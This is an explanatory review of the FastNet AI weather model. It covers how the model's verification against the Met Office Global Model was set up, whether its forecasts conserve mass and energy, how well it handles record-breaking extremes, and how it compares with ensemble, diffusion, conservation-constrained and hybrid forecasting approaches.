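Daub and colleagues calculated ACC for temperature at 850 hPa and sea-level pressure in the tropics (30°S to 30°N), the rest of the northern hemisphere and the rest of the southern hemisphere. FastNet scored higher than the Global Model in every case except sea-level pressure in the southern region. The two models were scored against different analyses, which may explain the exception. Surface observations are sparse over the Southern Ocean, so an analysis there depends more on the model that produced it, and the Global Model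 may have gained more from being scored against its own.

### Which map counts as the truth

For version 1.0, Daub and colleagues compared FastNet with ERA5, but compared the Global Model with the Met Office's own operational analysis. In the preprint on the loss functions, Dunstan and colleagues compared all the models with ERA5, according to most of the accuracy chart captions. They give no reference on the chart of relative skill against the Global Model. The Met Office and the Alan Turing Institute's model card doesn't resolve this, because its sentence on the subject breaks off after "the Met Office Global Model operational".

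The choice matters because two analyses of the same moment differ. A Global Model forecast starts from the Met Office's analysis, so it has an error from the start if ERA5 is the reference. Suppose the two analyses differ by 0.6 °C and this difference is unrelated to the forecast's other errors. The squared errors then add, so a 12-hour forecast with an RMSE of 1.0 °C against its own analysis would have an RMSE of √(1.0² + 0.6²) = 1.17 °C against ERA5, an increase of 17%. The RMSE of a seven-day forecast would rise only from 3.5 °C to 3.55 °C. Using ERA5 for both models would therefore exaggerate FastNet's lead mainly in the first few days.

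*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) gives the same warning. It says that some AI models' margins over ECMWF's physics-based system are probably overstated, because the comparison scored that system against ERA5.

The choice of reference can change which model scores better. *Beyond the record* (2026) compares HRES with three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, on record-breaking weather in 2020. For heat and cold records identified in ERA5, all three AI models had a lower RMSE than HRES when ERA5 was the reference, but HRES had the lowest when the reference was the analysis its own forecasts start from. For heat, this reversal remained even when the researchers kept only the records that both HRES and the AI model had correctly forecast. For record winds, HRES had a lower error than the AI models with either reference.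 A yearly average would probably shift less than the scores for these rare events, but FastNet's margin over the Global Model is modest for some variables.

The version 1.0 result does not have this problem, because each model was scored against the reference that suited it. FastNet still led on five of the six quantities throughout the first four days. Version 1.1 has an RMSE close to that of an MSE-trained model, so its overall lead probably does not depend on the reference either, though the size of its short-range lead might.

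For geopotential, the Global Model lost its lead after four days in the version 1.0 report but kept it until six days in the tests of the MSE and MSH versions. This is surprising because scoring the Global Model against ERA5 should have raised its errors and made it lose its lead sooner. Differences in how the developers trained the versions may explain the change, but the later preprint gives too little detail to tell.

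Comparing forecasts directly with observations would avoid favouring either analysis. Chappell and colleagues did this for the UK model, but both reports on the global model rely on analyses alone.

### Starting from ERA5

Starting from ERA5 gave FastNet an advantage, both because ERA5 includes late observations and because FastNet had trained on the same kind of map. The Global Model started from the analysis that forecasters had at the time.

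This arrangement is common in research on AI models. Brocker et al. (2026) single out a 2024 ECMWF study of Pangu-Weather because it gave the AI model and the physics-based model the same starting conditions, which earlier studies typically had not done. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) uses GraphCast and Pangu-Weather forecasts started from ERA5 for its main comparison, and forecasts started from ECMWF's operational analyses for a separate operational comparison.

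An experiment with Pangu-Weather gives some idea of how much accuracy FastNet might lose. Buttery (2026), in *Investigations into the Reaction of the Pangu ML Weather Model*, started Pangu-Weather from the conditions used by the Unified Model, the Met Office software behind the Global Model. At every step, these forecasts were further from ERA5 than forecasts started from ERA5. The gap narrowed at first, as Pangu-Weather reduced differences fixed to particular places, then widened as the forecasts of large weather systems diverged. Six-hour steps, which FastNet uses, reduced the fixed differences better than 24-hour steps.

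Some of that gap comes from differences between the Met Office's analysis and ERA5, not from lost accuracy. The Met Office's analysis isn't necessarily worse, but a forecast that started from it and stayed close to the Met Office's later analyses would still appear wrong when compared with ERA5. Buttery planned a similar analysis of FastNet if time allowed. The Met Office's live trial avoids the problem by starting FastNet and the Global Model from the same analysis.

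Developers can also adapt a model to operational analyses through training, as ECMWF did with AIFS Single, the version of AIFS that makes one forecast at a time. *AIFS Single 1.1.0* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2026) describes pre-training the model on ERA5 and then fine-tuning it entirely on ECMWF's operational analyses from 2016 to 2022. An earlier version was first fine-tuned on ERA5, and dropping that stage was associated with better forecasts. FastNet v1.1 has not been fine-tuned on operational analyses for live use.

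### A coarse grid and a single year

The developers converted all the forecasts to a grid with points 1.5° apart, about 167 kilometres at the equator, before scoring them. For FastNet, they used a method that averages over area. Averaging a 400-kilometre wave over 167 kilometres lowers its amplitude by about a quarter and removes almost half its power, while a 4,000-kilometre wave loses less than 1% of either.

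The conversion to 1.5° both hurts and helps the Global Model in this comparison. The Global Model has a much finer grid than FastNet, but scores at 1.5° don't reflect the local detail that FastNet cannot represent. The coarser grid also removes much of the double penalty that the Global Model would incur when that detail was slightly misplaced. The scores are a reasonable test of how well the two models forecast large weather systems, but a poor guide to how well they forecast the wind in a particular valley or along a stretch of coast.

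The coarse grid may also help explain why the new training appears to reduce accuracy so little. A coarse grid reduces the contribution of the smallest scales, where the MSH loss restores the most power and misplaced detail adds the most error. On a finer grid, the MSE and MSH versions might differ more in RMSE.

All the scores come from about 730 forecasts, two a day throughout 2022. Successive forecasts cover much of the same weather, so one persistent weather pattern can affect a dozen or more of them. The test also covers only one winter in each hemisphere, and La Niña, a cooling of the tropical Pacific that shifts weather patterns around the world, lasted all year. A one-year test is normal in this field, and an advantage across most variables and lead times is unlikely to be chance, but differences of one or two per cent between versions of FastNet are less certain.

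### The leading models in 2026

GraphCast is no longer the best AI weather model. Google's WeatherNext 2 had become the leading global model by 2025, and in September 2026 Rasp and colleagues reported that WeatherNext 3 beats it by roughly 5% on upper-air variables several days ahead. This is a gain of about six hours of lead time, so the new model's forecast for 6 p.m. is as good as the older model's forecast for noon. They note that forecasting has traditionally gained about one day of lead time per decade. At that rate, gaining six hours would have taken two and a half years, but WeatherNext 2 was little more than a year old when they reported the improvement.

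Rasp and colleagues also compared WeatherNext 3 with the second version of AIFS ENS, ECMWF's AI ensemble, using live data from 1 July to 11 August 2026. WeatherNext 3 was about 10% better on upper-air variables in the first week of the forecast. They advise against drawing strong conclusions from small differences in a six-week sample.

These percentages are not comparable with FastNet's. They are based on the CRPS of ensemble forecasts, while FastNet's developers report RMSE. Researchers could also score FastNet with the CRPS, which for a single forecast is the average size of the error. Rasp and colleagues also used a different reference, ECMWF's operational analyses instead of ERA5.

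AIFS Single is a closer match to FastNet because it also makes a single forecast and ECMWF trains it on squared error. Moldovan and colleagues report that version 1.1.0, which went into operation in August 2025, improved overall skill by 4% to 6% over its pre-operational predecessor. They attribute most of the upper-air improvement to additional training data. AIFS Single's ERA5 training data runs to 2022, two years later than FastNet's, so more recent data might also improve FastNet's accuracy.

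The changes in FastNet v1.1 were not meant to lower its RMSE, so v1.1 probably trails the best models of 2026 by more than v1.0 trailed GraphCast.

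## Do these forecasts obey the laws of physics?

FastNet's forecasts obey the laws of physics only to the extent that the model has learned them from its training data. Nothing in FastNet or its loss function requires a forecast to conserve air, water or energy. The developers' phrase "physical consistency" can refer to three properties, and their experiments provide much more evidence about some than others.

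### Structure, relations and conservation

A forecast has realistic structure when it has the right amount of variation at each scale, with sharp fronts and no honeycomb pattern. The evidence for FastNet is strongest on realistic structure, which the power spectra for 2022 measure directly.

In a forecast with realistic relations between variables, for example, the wind fits the pressure pattern around it. There is less evidence on this property. It comes mainly from the joint errors in pressure and wind during strong winds, which the new training changed only subtly. The maps of Storm Ciarán don't test this property, because Dunstan and colleagues calculated the winds in them from geopotential alone.

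Conservation is the strictest of the three properties. The total mass of dry air in the atmosphere should not change over ten days. Water vapour should change only through processes such as evaporation and condensation, and energy only through radiation and exchanges with the surface. The preprint reports no tests of these. Nobody could fully check FastNet's water budget anyway, because the model predicts neither rain nor evaporation.

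### What the loss function compares

The formulas show why conservation was never part of the training. Each new term takes something from the forecast, takes the same thing from ERA5, and penalises the difference. The gradient term for temperature, for instance, is

(gradient of forecast temperature − gradient of ERA5 temperature)²

A term based on a physical law would compare parts of the forecast with one another, and would not need ERA5 at all:

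(forecast wind − wind calculated from forecast geopotential)²

FastNet's loss has no term of this second kind. The MSH loss scores each variable separately at each scale, and the gradient terms also treat each variable separately. The wind-speed term combines two outputs, but both are components of the same wind. Any improvement in the fit between wind and pressure is therefore indirect.

For example, a forecast's temperature and geopotential can contradict each other. Warm air takes up more room than cold air, so the temperature and moisture of a layer determine how thick it is. Between 850 and 500 hPa, warming the air by 1 °C makes the layer about 15.5 metres thicker. FastNet predicts the temperature and the heights of the pressure levels separately. If it warmed the layer by 1 °C and left the heights unchanged, the loss would include the error in whichever field differed from ERA5, but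 no extra penalty for the contradiction between them.

Mass is a clearer example. Suppose one forecast makes surface pressure 1 hPa too high everywhere, and another makes it 1 hPa too high over half the globe and 1 hPa too low over the other half. Both have a mean squared error of 1 hPa². But the first adds about ten kilograms of air over every square metre of the Earth, or about five trillion tonnes in total, while the second only puts air in the wrong place. The gradient terms penalise only the second forecast, because an error that is the same everywhere has no gradient.

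### The developers' case

Dunstan and colleagues describe the design of FastNet's loss function as a simple and effective way of incorporating "expert domain knowledge", and do not claim to have built physical laws into the model. Their description is reasonable, because meteorologists know three things that ordinary squared error does not account for: real weather keeps its small-scale variation from one day to the next, a pattern shaped like the model's own mesh cannot be real, and in a damaging gale an error in wind speed usually matters more than one in direction.

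Comparing the forecast with ERA5 also has an advantage over enforcing a simple equation such as geostrophic balance. Real winds depart from that balance, especially near fronts and storm centres, and a term that enforced it would suppress those departures. ERA5 includes them because it comes partly from a physics-based model, so a forecast that resembles ERA5 in more respects should reproduce more of its physics.

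The weakness of learning by imitation is that a model is only as good as its examples. The Met Office's *AI in weather science* names "lack of understanding of the physics" as a possible drawback of AI models. Dunstan and colleagues expect better physical consistency to help AI models cope with conditions that were not in their training data, but their experiments do not test this.

### Testing conservation and balance

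*PhysMetrics.Weather* (Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues, June 2026) examines other AI models more broadly, using nine measures. Three cover the conservation of dry air, water vapour and total energy, and three cover the spectrum of the wind. The other three cover relations between variables: the balance of wind and pressure, the link between a layer's temperature and its thickness, and the rate at which temperature falls with height.

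They applied the measures to ten-day forecasts starting at midnight on each day of 2020. They tested GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, FuXi, ECMWF's physics-based HRES, and NeuralGCM, a hybrid that combines a conventional equation solver with neural networks. They did not test FastNet.

These are some of the results for the full ten days:

| | HRES | Pangu-Weather | GraphCast | NeuralGCM | FuXi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
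| Dry air, change per day | +0.0003% | +0.0023% | −0.0031% | −0.0001% | not tested |
| Water vapour, drift per day relative to ERA5 | −0.10% | −0.27% | +0.18% | +0.02% | not tested |
| Total energy, drift per day relative to ERA5 | −0.010% | −0.018% | −0.002% | +0.003% | not tested |
| Excess wind–pressure imbalance on day ten | 0.2 m/s | 1.8 m/s | 2.1 m/s | −0.5 m/s | 28.8 m/s |

Kasteleyn and colleagues conclude that models trained only on point-by-point errors tend to drift away from physical laws, and that NeuralGCM stays much closer to them. The table mostly supports this. GraphCast loses dry air while gaining water vapour, and Pangu-Weather dries the atmosphere by nearly 3% in ten days. But HRES, which solves the physical equations, loses about 1% of its water vapour, and its energy drifts more than GraphCast's. Kasteleyn and colleagues find this unsurprising, since forecasting centres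 tune such models for accuracy over days rather than for conservation over years.

NeuralGCM's near-zero drift in dry air is less meaningful than it seems, because it comes largely from ERA5. The calculation depends on surface pressure, which gives the weight of the air above each point, and for NeuralGCM Kasteleyn and colleagues used the surface pressure from ERA5.

The leaks are also small on the scale of a weather forecast. GraphCast's loss of dry air adds up to about 0.03% in ten days, which would lower the average surface pressure by 0.3 hPa. Storm Ciarán's central pressure fell by more than a hundred times that much in a day. Conservation matters far more in climate simulations, where a steady leak can build up for decades. For a ten-day forecast, a mismatch between wind and pressure is probably a more serious fault than a leak.

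To measure that mismatch, Kasteleyn and colleagues compared each model's predicted wind with the geostrophic wind calculated from its own geopotential. They subtracted the mismatch found in ERA5, so the ideal score is zero and a negative score means the forecast is too close to geostrophic balance. FuXi's score is very poor. They describe its wind and pressure fields as becoming decoupled, and they found excess small-scale energy in its winds, which they think may be artificial noise. Similar noise in its geopotential, if present, could explain much of the imbalance, because even slight ripples there add large false winds to the calculated geostrophic wind.

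FastNet's gradient terms remove ripples of that kind, so they should improve this score even though they don't compare wind with pressure. There is no similar reason to expect the new training to reduce leaks of air or water.

In all the AI models, and in NeuralGCM, the mismatch between temperature and layer thickness was smaller than in ERA5. Kasteleyn and colleagues attribute this to smoothing, which produces calm, artificially balanced states. A blurred forecast can therefore seem to obey this law better than the reference does, and a sharper FastNet might show a larger mismatch because it had become more realistic.

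Anyone could test whether FastNet's forecasts obey the laws of physics. The framework is open source, version 1.1 of FastNet is public, and FastNet predicts all six quantities that the measures use, including surface pressure.

### Weather without precedent

Physical laws should matter most when the past offers little guidance. A physics-based model solves the same equations for a record heatwave as for an ordinary afternoon, while an AI model has only its training examples. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, *Science Advances*, April 2026) tested whether this difference affects forecasts. Dumé covered the study in the magazine Physics World in June.

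Zhang and colleagues found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest winds in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 for each point on land and each month of the year. They then looked for values in 2018 and 2020 that broke these records. In 2020 they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Each place and time is counted separately, so one heatwave can account for thousands of records.

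They compared HRES with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, and with operational versions of the first two. Over all the weather of 2020, the AI models mostly had lower errors than HRES. But HRES did better on record-breaking heat, cold and wind at nearly all lead times. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the old record was broken. The forecasts behaved as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. HRES had a much smaller bias of this kind.

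Erich Fischer, one of the researchers, called the study a "warning shot" against replacing conventional models too quickly (Tandon, 2026, *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*, Carbon Brief).

*Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 73 peer-reviewed studies, supports this result. It found that AI models are generally competitive on extremes with precedents in the training data, but that physics-based models still did better on record-breaking events. However, only a handful of the studies covered such events, and almost all of those tested deterministic models trained on squared error.

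### Missing examples or averaging?

The dispute centres on that last point, because a model trained on squared error would underestimate records even if it had seen plenty of them. If, given today's weather, tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36, 38, 40 or 42 °C, the best forecast by squared error is the average, 39 °C. On days that turn out hotter than 39 °C, this forecast is too low by 2 degrees on average, and on days above 41 °C it is too low by 3. The error grows with the severity of the event, even though no forecast could have a lower expected squared error and the example involves no extrapolation.

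*Beyond the record* makes this objection to Zhang and colleagues' argument about growing errors. Zhang and colleagues knew that choosing cases by their outcome can mislead, so they added tests that also counted false alarms, and one limited to cases in which both HRES and GraphCast had forecast a record. HRES still performed better. But these tests do not distinguish a model that cannot produce a record from one that smooths it out by averaging.

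HRES's advantage was greatest in the shortest forecasts. Averaging should do more harm at longer lead times, when the range of possible outcomes is wider, so this pattern fits a shortage of examples better than it fits blurring. It also fits the choice of reference, since Zhang and colleagues scored HRES against its own analysis, which helps HRES most at short range. The pattern is weak evidence, though, because HRES's own errors also grow with lead time.

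Testing AI models that do not average is a better way to separate the explanations. University researchers, not the developers of the three models, ran such tests in the two most detailed replies. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two AI ensembles from Google with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on heat over land in 2022. Between 39% and 45% of record temperatures were higher than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble. For the AI ensembles, the share was 9% to 21%, depending on the model and lead time.

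Britain's heatwave of July 2022 is one of their examples. In forecasts made twelve hours ahead for midday in London on 19 July, every member of ECMWF's ensemble was too cool, while the AI ensembles gave a substantial probability to temperatures near the observed one.

The physics-based ensemble had too narrow a range, so this result does not show that AI models represent heat better than the equations do. A standard statistical correction cut that ensemble's missed records to between 9% and 16%, level with the AI models, but the AI ensembles still did better than the corrected version on a fuller score for the probability of a record. The ranking also depended on the reference data. Against weather stations, the AI ensembles missed about half the records and ECMWF's ensemble missed 62% to 63%, but against ERA5 neither was consistently better.

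*Beyond the record* reports similar results for heat with four AI ensembles, but less favourable ones for wind. In two-day forecasts of record winds, three of the four beat ECMWF's ensemble by 16% to 19%, and the other was 29% worse. In ten-day forecasts of winds far above the old record, only one still did better than ECMWF's.

Forecasts from deterministic models may also contain more information about extremes than their mild values suggest. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* applied the same statistical recalibration to each model's forecasts before scoring them. After recalibration, forecasts from GraphCast and FuXi carried the most information about extremes in most settings, even at record-breaking thresholds. Part of the shortfall that Zhang and colleagues measured therefore probably arises because the models underestimate how strong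 extremes will be, not because they miss them entirely.

### What a sharper loss could fix

The MSH loss corrects for the strength a model loses by averaging, so it could plausibly recover some of that shortfall. It should help most with record winds, which often cover small areas and are badly weakened by blurring. It would change heatwave forecasts much less, because heatwaves are broad and smooth.

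FastNet's new training uses the same ERA5 maps as the old training. If those maps contain no examples of a certain kind of event, the model cannot learn what that event looks like from any term in the loss.

How often this matters depends on whether "unprecedented" means new to one region or new to the whole world. A temperature that breaks the record in London is ordinary in many other places, and a global model is trained on data from all of them. Messori and colleagues cite work on the Dubai rainfall of April 2024, which was about twice the largest amount in the training data for that region. GraphCast and AIFS forecast it up to eight days ahead, apparently because they had learned from similar events elsewhere. Messori and colleagues also cite an experiment in which researchers removed strong tropical cyclones from the training data of Nvidia's FourCastNet. The retrained model predicted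 category 5 storms poorly, having seen none from any part of the world.

Zhang and colleagues suggest adding simulated extremes to the training data, or combining AI with physical equations. They expected AI ensembles to have much the same trouble with record-breaking weather, because the ensembles are trained on the same data. The 2022 heat results count against this, though Wessel and colleagues acknowledge that their study does not rule out limits on extrapolation.

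Neither storm in the FastNet research settles the question. Dunstan and colleagues call Hurricane Ian "out of sample" because it happened after the training period, not because it was stronger than any storm in the data. A more informative test would repeat the FourCastNet experiment with two copies of FastNet, both trained without strong cyclones but only one with the MSH loss. The difference between their forecasts of a category 5 storm would show how much a sharper loss can help without examples of such storms in the training data.

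## What other ways are there to make AI forecasts realistic?

FastNet's developers sharpened its single forecast by changing the loss function. The main alternative is to train a model to make several different forecasts, scoring them as a group. Predicting the average of the possible outcomes, the main cause of blurring, then no longer gives the best score. Other researchers correct a model's output so that it conserves air, water and energy, or keep a conventional equation solver and use AI for the rest.

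### Scoring several forecasts together

Probabilistic training, as researchers call this method, usually relies on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For an ensemble of M forecasts, x₁ to x_M, and a true value y,

CRPS = (1/M) Σ_j |x_j − y| − (1/2M²) Σ_j Σ_k |x_j − x_k|

The first part is the forecasts' average error, and the second is a credit for the differences between them. With two forecasts, the credit is a quarter of the gap between them.

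Suppose a storm of strength 10 is equally likely to hit or miss a town. The table gives the CRPS of three pairs of forecasts, where lower scores are better.

| Pair of forecasts | If the storm hits | If it misses | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 and 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 10 and 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Squared error favours a forecast of 5, but under this score two forecasts of 5 do twice as badly as one forecast with the storm and one without. Exaggerating the difference does not help, because a pair of 20 and 0 scores 5 on average, the same as two forecasts of 5.

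In practice the model cannot ensure that one forecast is 10 and the other is 0, because it makes each one from its own random numbers. If each forecast independently has an even chance of being 10 or 0, the two will agree half the time, and their average score will be 3.75, which is still better than 5.

With so few forecasts, the formula gives too little credit for their differences. A "fair" version corrects this by raising the credit to half the gap when there are two forecasts. But if one of them is exactly right, the other can take any value without affecting the score, because its error and the credit cancel. ECMWF therefore trains on a mixture of 95% fair and 5% standard CRPS.

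### ECMWF's ensemble model

*AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) applied this score to ECMWF's AI model. During training, every forecast in the ensemble starts from the same ERA5 map but receives different random noise at each step, which the network learns to turn into plausible differences in the weather. ERA5 supplies only one outcome for each starting map, but that is enough for training. The 0.25° version was trained with two forecasts at a time, yet it can produce an ensemble of any size.

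When ECMWF trained the model on squared error, its forecasts lost more small-scale power with each day. When trained on CRPS instead, the model produced spectra that hardly changed with lead time, apart from a slight excess of small-scale power in geopotential at 500 hPa. For most upper-air variables, the CRPS version also scored 5% to 20% better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble between February and September 2024. Both ensembles started from the same operational conditions, so this was a fairer comparison than FastNet's with the Global Model. The AI ensemble did worse high in the atmosphere, at about 100 hPa and above.

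In an early version, small-scale power grew during the forecast, the opposite of blurring, and the contour lines of geopotential became wiggly. Lang and colleagues attribute this to the model adding a predicted change to the previous map. To move a storm, the change must cancel the storm exactly at its old position, and any remainder stays on the map for the next step. They therefore smoothed the previous map to about 2.5° before adding the change. FastNet adds its changes to the unsmoothed map, so similar remainders may help its honeycomb pattern grow with lead time. Nvidia's *FourCastNet 3* avoids the problem by predicting the next map directly.

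### Scoring patterns as well as points

ECMWF calculated the CRPS separately at each grid point, so the score doesn't measure whether the values at different points fit together. *FourCastNet 3* gives the example of taking a perfect ensemble and randomly shuffling its forecasts at each point. Each point keeps the same set of values, so the score doesn't change, but every map now mixes values from unrelated forecasts.

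In *A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model with proper score*, Lang, Leutbecher and Maciel (2025) used simple waves to show that a point-by-point score can miss errors in wavelength. They scored ensembles of eight waves in random positions against a target wave, and repeated this 4,000 times. The point-by-point score was the same whatever the wavelength of the forecast waves. When they split the waves into three ranges of scale and scored each range separately, the correct wavelength scored best.

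They then trained AIFS-CRPS with a two-scale version, which smooths each map, scores the smoothed map and the leftover detail separately, and adds the two scores. In daily forecasts for 2019, the new model was as accurate as the old one, and its small-scale variation was closer to ERA5's. Geopotential improved most, although some mismatch remained at the smallest scales.

ECMWF put this loss into operation on 12 May 2026. ECMWF's model card, *AIFS ENS v2*, describes an ensemble of 51 forecasts, each 15 days long, run four times a day. The new loss replaced the smoothing of the previous map. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report fewer false patterns and better structure across scales in *Implementation of AIFS v2*. They credit these improvements to the new loss together with changes to the network's links and limits on its output.

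FourCastNet 3's training loss combines the point-by-point CRPS with a second CRPS for the strength of each spherical harmonic wave. In forecasts 15 days ahead, averaged over 2020, the model's power stayed within about 20% of ERA5's even at small scales, and its spectra remained realistic for up to 60 days. Its developers think the loss and the network's design, which follows the geometry of the sphere, both contributed.

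In a later ECMWF study, *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models to scale-aware scoring*, Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield (2026) compared twelve loss functions on one 1° model. Every loss function that explicitly accounted for scale made the forecasts more realistic. Lang and colleagues suspect that the largest differences between the loss functions came from how much weight each gave to each scale. If so, FastNet's extra weights for small scales may matter as much as the formula of its MSH loss.

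### Diffusion models

Google DeepMind's GenCast, first described in 2023, is a diffusion model, the type of AI behind many image generators. In training, the computer adds random noise to a real weather map, and the network learns to recover the map from the noisy version and the weather that came before. To make a forecast, the network starts with pure noise and removes it in stages, with large patterns emerging before fine detail.

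At each stage the network still estimates an average, but only over maps that fit what has already emerged. In the earlier example of a storm that may hit cell A or cell B, once a faint sign of the storm appears in A, the later stages strengthen it there, producing one full-strength storm. Starting again from different noise may put the storm in B.

The drawback is that every forecast step needs many passes through the network. *FourCastNet 3* reports that GenCast took eight minutes to make one 15-day forecast in 12-hour steps, while FourCastNet 3 took one minute in six-hour steps, on different hardware. GenCast was very slightly more accurate. The paper also reports that GenCast and AIFS-CRPS built up excess power at small scales, though Nvidia's team wrote it and was describing competitors' models.

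Both organisations that began with diffusion have since developed models trained on the CRPS. ECMWF's first AI ensemble was a diffusion model, and WeatherBELL's *ECMWF AIFS Ensemble v1 Release and More* quotes the notice that a new version would replace it in July 2025. Google DeepMind's *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) introduces FGN and reports that it significantly outperforms the leading models of the time.

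FGN's forecasts have realistic relationships between places, even though its training scores each location separately with the CRPS. Training with the CRPS therefore need not produce inconsistent maps, although the score allows them. FGN creates its ensemble by making small random changes to the model itself. Each change affects the whole map at once, which probably helps to keep neighbouring places consistent.

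### Does an ensemble guarantee realistic forecasts?

The existing remedy for blurring is to run a model several times, but the Met Office wrote in its press release that this "still does not guarantee a physically realistic structure for each individual forecast".

This is true, especially of the first AI ensembles, which combined models trained on squared error. Their individual forecasts were blurred and differed too little from one another. Probabilistic training removes the blur but can leave other faults, such as the ripples in early versions of AIFS-CRPS and the hexagons that Rasp and colleagues found in Google's forecasts.

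But FastNet's MSH loss doesn't guarantee realistic forecasts either, since it didn't remove the honeycomb pattern. The press release also omits how well the better ensembles now perform. FourCastNet 3's individual forecasts have realistic spectra, and the winds fitted the pressure pattern in its forecasts of Storm Dennis, which hit Britain and Ireland in February 2020.

The FastNet preprint is more positive about ensembles. Dunstan and colleagues write that, according to several studies, probabilistic training can "effectively" remove the loss of small-scale power. They say they used single forecasts for simplicity, but suggest that their changes to the loss function would suit probabilistic models equally well, perhaps without some of the trade-offs.

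ECMWF's two-scale experiment supports that suggestion, because its forecasts became more realistic without becoming less accurate. Smoothing a forecast does not improve its CRPS, so sharper forecasts need not score worse. However, ECMWF was removing excess detail, whereas FastNet's MSH loss restores missing detail, so the experiment does not test that loss directly.

### Enforcing conservation

None of these methods requires a forecast to conserve anything. Sha, Schreck and colleagues (2025), in *Improving AI weather prediction models using global mass and energy conservation schemes*, added that requirement to a 1° version of FuXi. After each six-hour step, in training as well as in forecasting, the computer makes four corrections in a fixed order:

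1. It sets negative humidity and rainfall to zero.
2. It adjusts humidity so that the total mass of dry air matches the starting map.
3. It scales rainfall so that the water budget balances.
4. It scales temperature so that the change in the atmosphere's energy equals the energy that entered minus the energy that left.

The second correction works because each layer between two fixed pressure levels has a fixed total mass, so less water means more dry air. In its simplest form, it is

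corrected humidity = 1 − (1 − humidity) × (starting dry air ÷ forecast dry air)

If the forecast has lost 0.002% of its dry air, about the size of the error in uncorrected FuXi, humidity of 10 grams per kilogram becomes 9.98.

The rainfall correction can be larger. Suppose evaporation adds 100 units of water to the air and the amount of water in the air rises by 2 units. Then 98 units must have fallen as rain. If the model's rainfall totals 105 units, the computer multiplies the rainfall everywhere by 98 ÷ 105, a cut of about 7%.

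Sha and colleagues compared forecasts for 2020 and 2021 from FuXi with and without the corrections. The corrections reduced the error in dry air by 80% to 95% and almost eliminated the errors in the water and energy budgets, as they were designed to. They also largely removed the drizzle that uncorrected FuXi produced over deserts and the South Pole. The corrected version's rainfall forecasts beat those of ECMWF's physics-based HRES by 5% to 7% after the third day, though they were slightly worse before that.

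Other variables improved too, mainly after day four. In their conclusion, Sha and colleagues put the typical gain at 5%, and up to 10% for moisture. But both versions beat HRES by nearly the same amounts at ten days, so the corrections alone probably contributed less.

The corrections had no effect on blurring, so the corrected version did not gain accuracy by smoothing. Both versions lost power beyond wavenumber 40, and they lost more at longer lead times. Conservation and sharpness are separate problems, and a model could combine these corrections with a loss function like FastNet's.

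FastNet could currently use only part of the scheme because it lacks the outputs needed for the water and energy corrections. The scheme also balances only global totals, so a forecast that moved a day's rain from Spain to France would still pass every check.

ECMWF uses a lighter constraint, which rules out impossible values but does not ensure that physical budgets balance. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) describes a final network layer that keeps values within physical limits, for example by preventing negative rainfall, and enforces some relationships between quantities. The operational ensemble adopted the same limits in May 2026, and Clare and colleagues report that this reduced false light rain.

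### Keeping the equations

Google's hybrid model, NeuralGCM, uses a solver to calculate large-scale air movement from the equations of motion. A neural network supplies the effects of processes too small or complicated for the solver, such as clouds. The developers wrote the solver so that training can trace a forecast error back through the equations and adjust the network. The network therefore learns to work with the solver over many steps.

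The equations make forecasts slower because a solver of this kind becomes unstable if its time step is too long for its grid. Jet-stream air moving at 100 metres per second crosses a 100-kilometre grid cell in about 17 minutes, so a solver limited to one cell per step would need more than 20 steps to cover the six hours that FastNet covers in one.

Keeping the equations does not ensure sharp forecasts either. NeuralGCM trains on the CRPS, including a score for individual waves, but only up to wavenumber 80, a wavelength of 500 kilometres. *FourCastNet 3* reports significant blurring in NeuralGCM's small scales. NeuralGCM did well in Kasteleyn and colleagues' conservation tests, so its strengths are roughly the opposite of the sharpest AI ensembles'. Sha and colleagues note that its developers have since extended it with satellite precipitation data. That avoids relying on ERA5's rainfall,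 which includes too much drizzle.

### Comparing the approaches

| Approach | Training | Forecasting | Sharpness of one forecast | Shows uncertainty? | Conservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New loss terms (FastNet v1.1) | Extra stage for the MSH loss; full retraining for the gradient terms | One pass per six hours | Much better than with MSE | No | Not enforced |
| CRPS (AIFS ENS v2, FourCastNet 3) | At least two forecasts per example | One pass per six hours for each forecast | Realistic, with small errors at the finest scales | Yes | Not enforced |
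| Diffusion (GenCast) | Learns to remove noise from maps | Many passes per step for each forecast | Sharp, with some excess detail | Yes | Not enforced |
| Conservation scheme (FuXi) | First phase takes 20% longer | One pass and four corrections per six hours | Still blurred | No | Global totals enforced |
| Hybrid (NeuralGCM) | Runs through the equation solver | Many short solver steps | Blurred at small scales | Yes | Better than most AI models |

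The computing power needed for probabilistic training varies widely. At 1°, ECMWF's AIFS-CRPS took about 256 processor-days, while the MSE-trained FastNet 1.0 took about 43 on older, slower processors. At 0.25°, FourCastNet 3 took about 3,700 processor-days, but ECMWF trained AIFS ENS v2 in about a week on 32 processors, or roughly 224 processor-days. An organisation with enough computing power to train FastNet at high resolution could therefore probably train an ensemble model too.

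An AI ensemble needs little computing compared with a conventional one. AIFS-CRPS takes about four minutes to produce a 15-day forecast at 0.25° on one processor, so 50 forecasts take a little over three hours on one processor, or about four minutes on 50. ECMWF says its first operational AI ensemble ran more than ten times as fast as the physics-based system and used about a thousandth of the energy.

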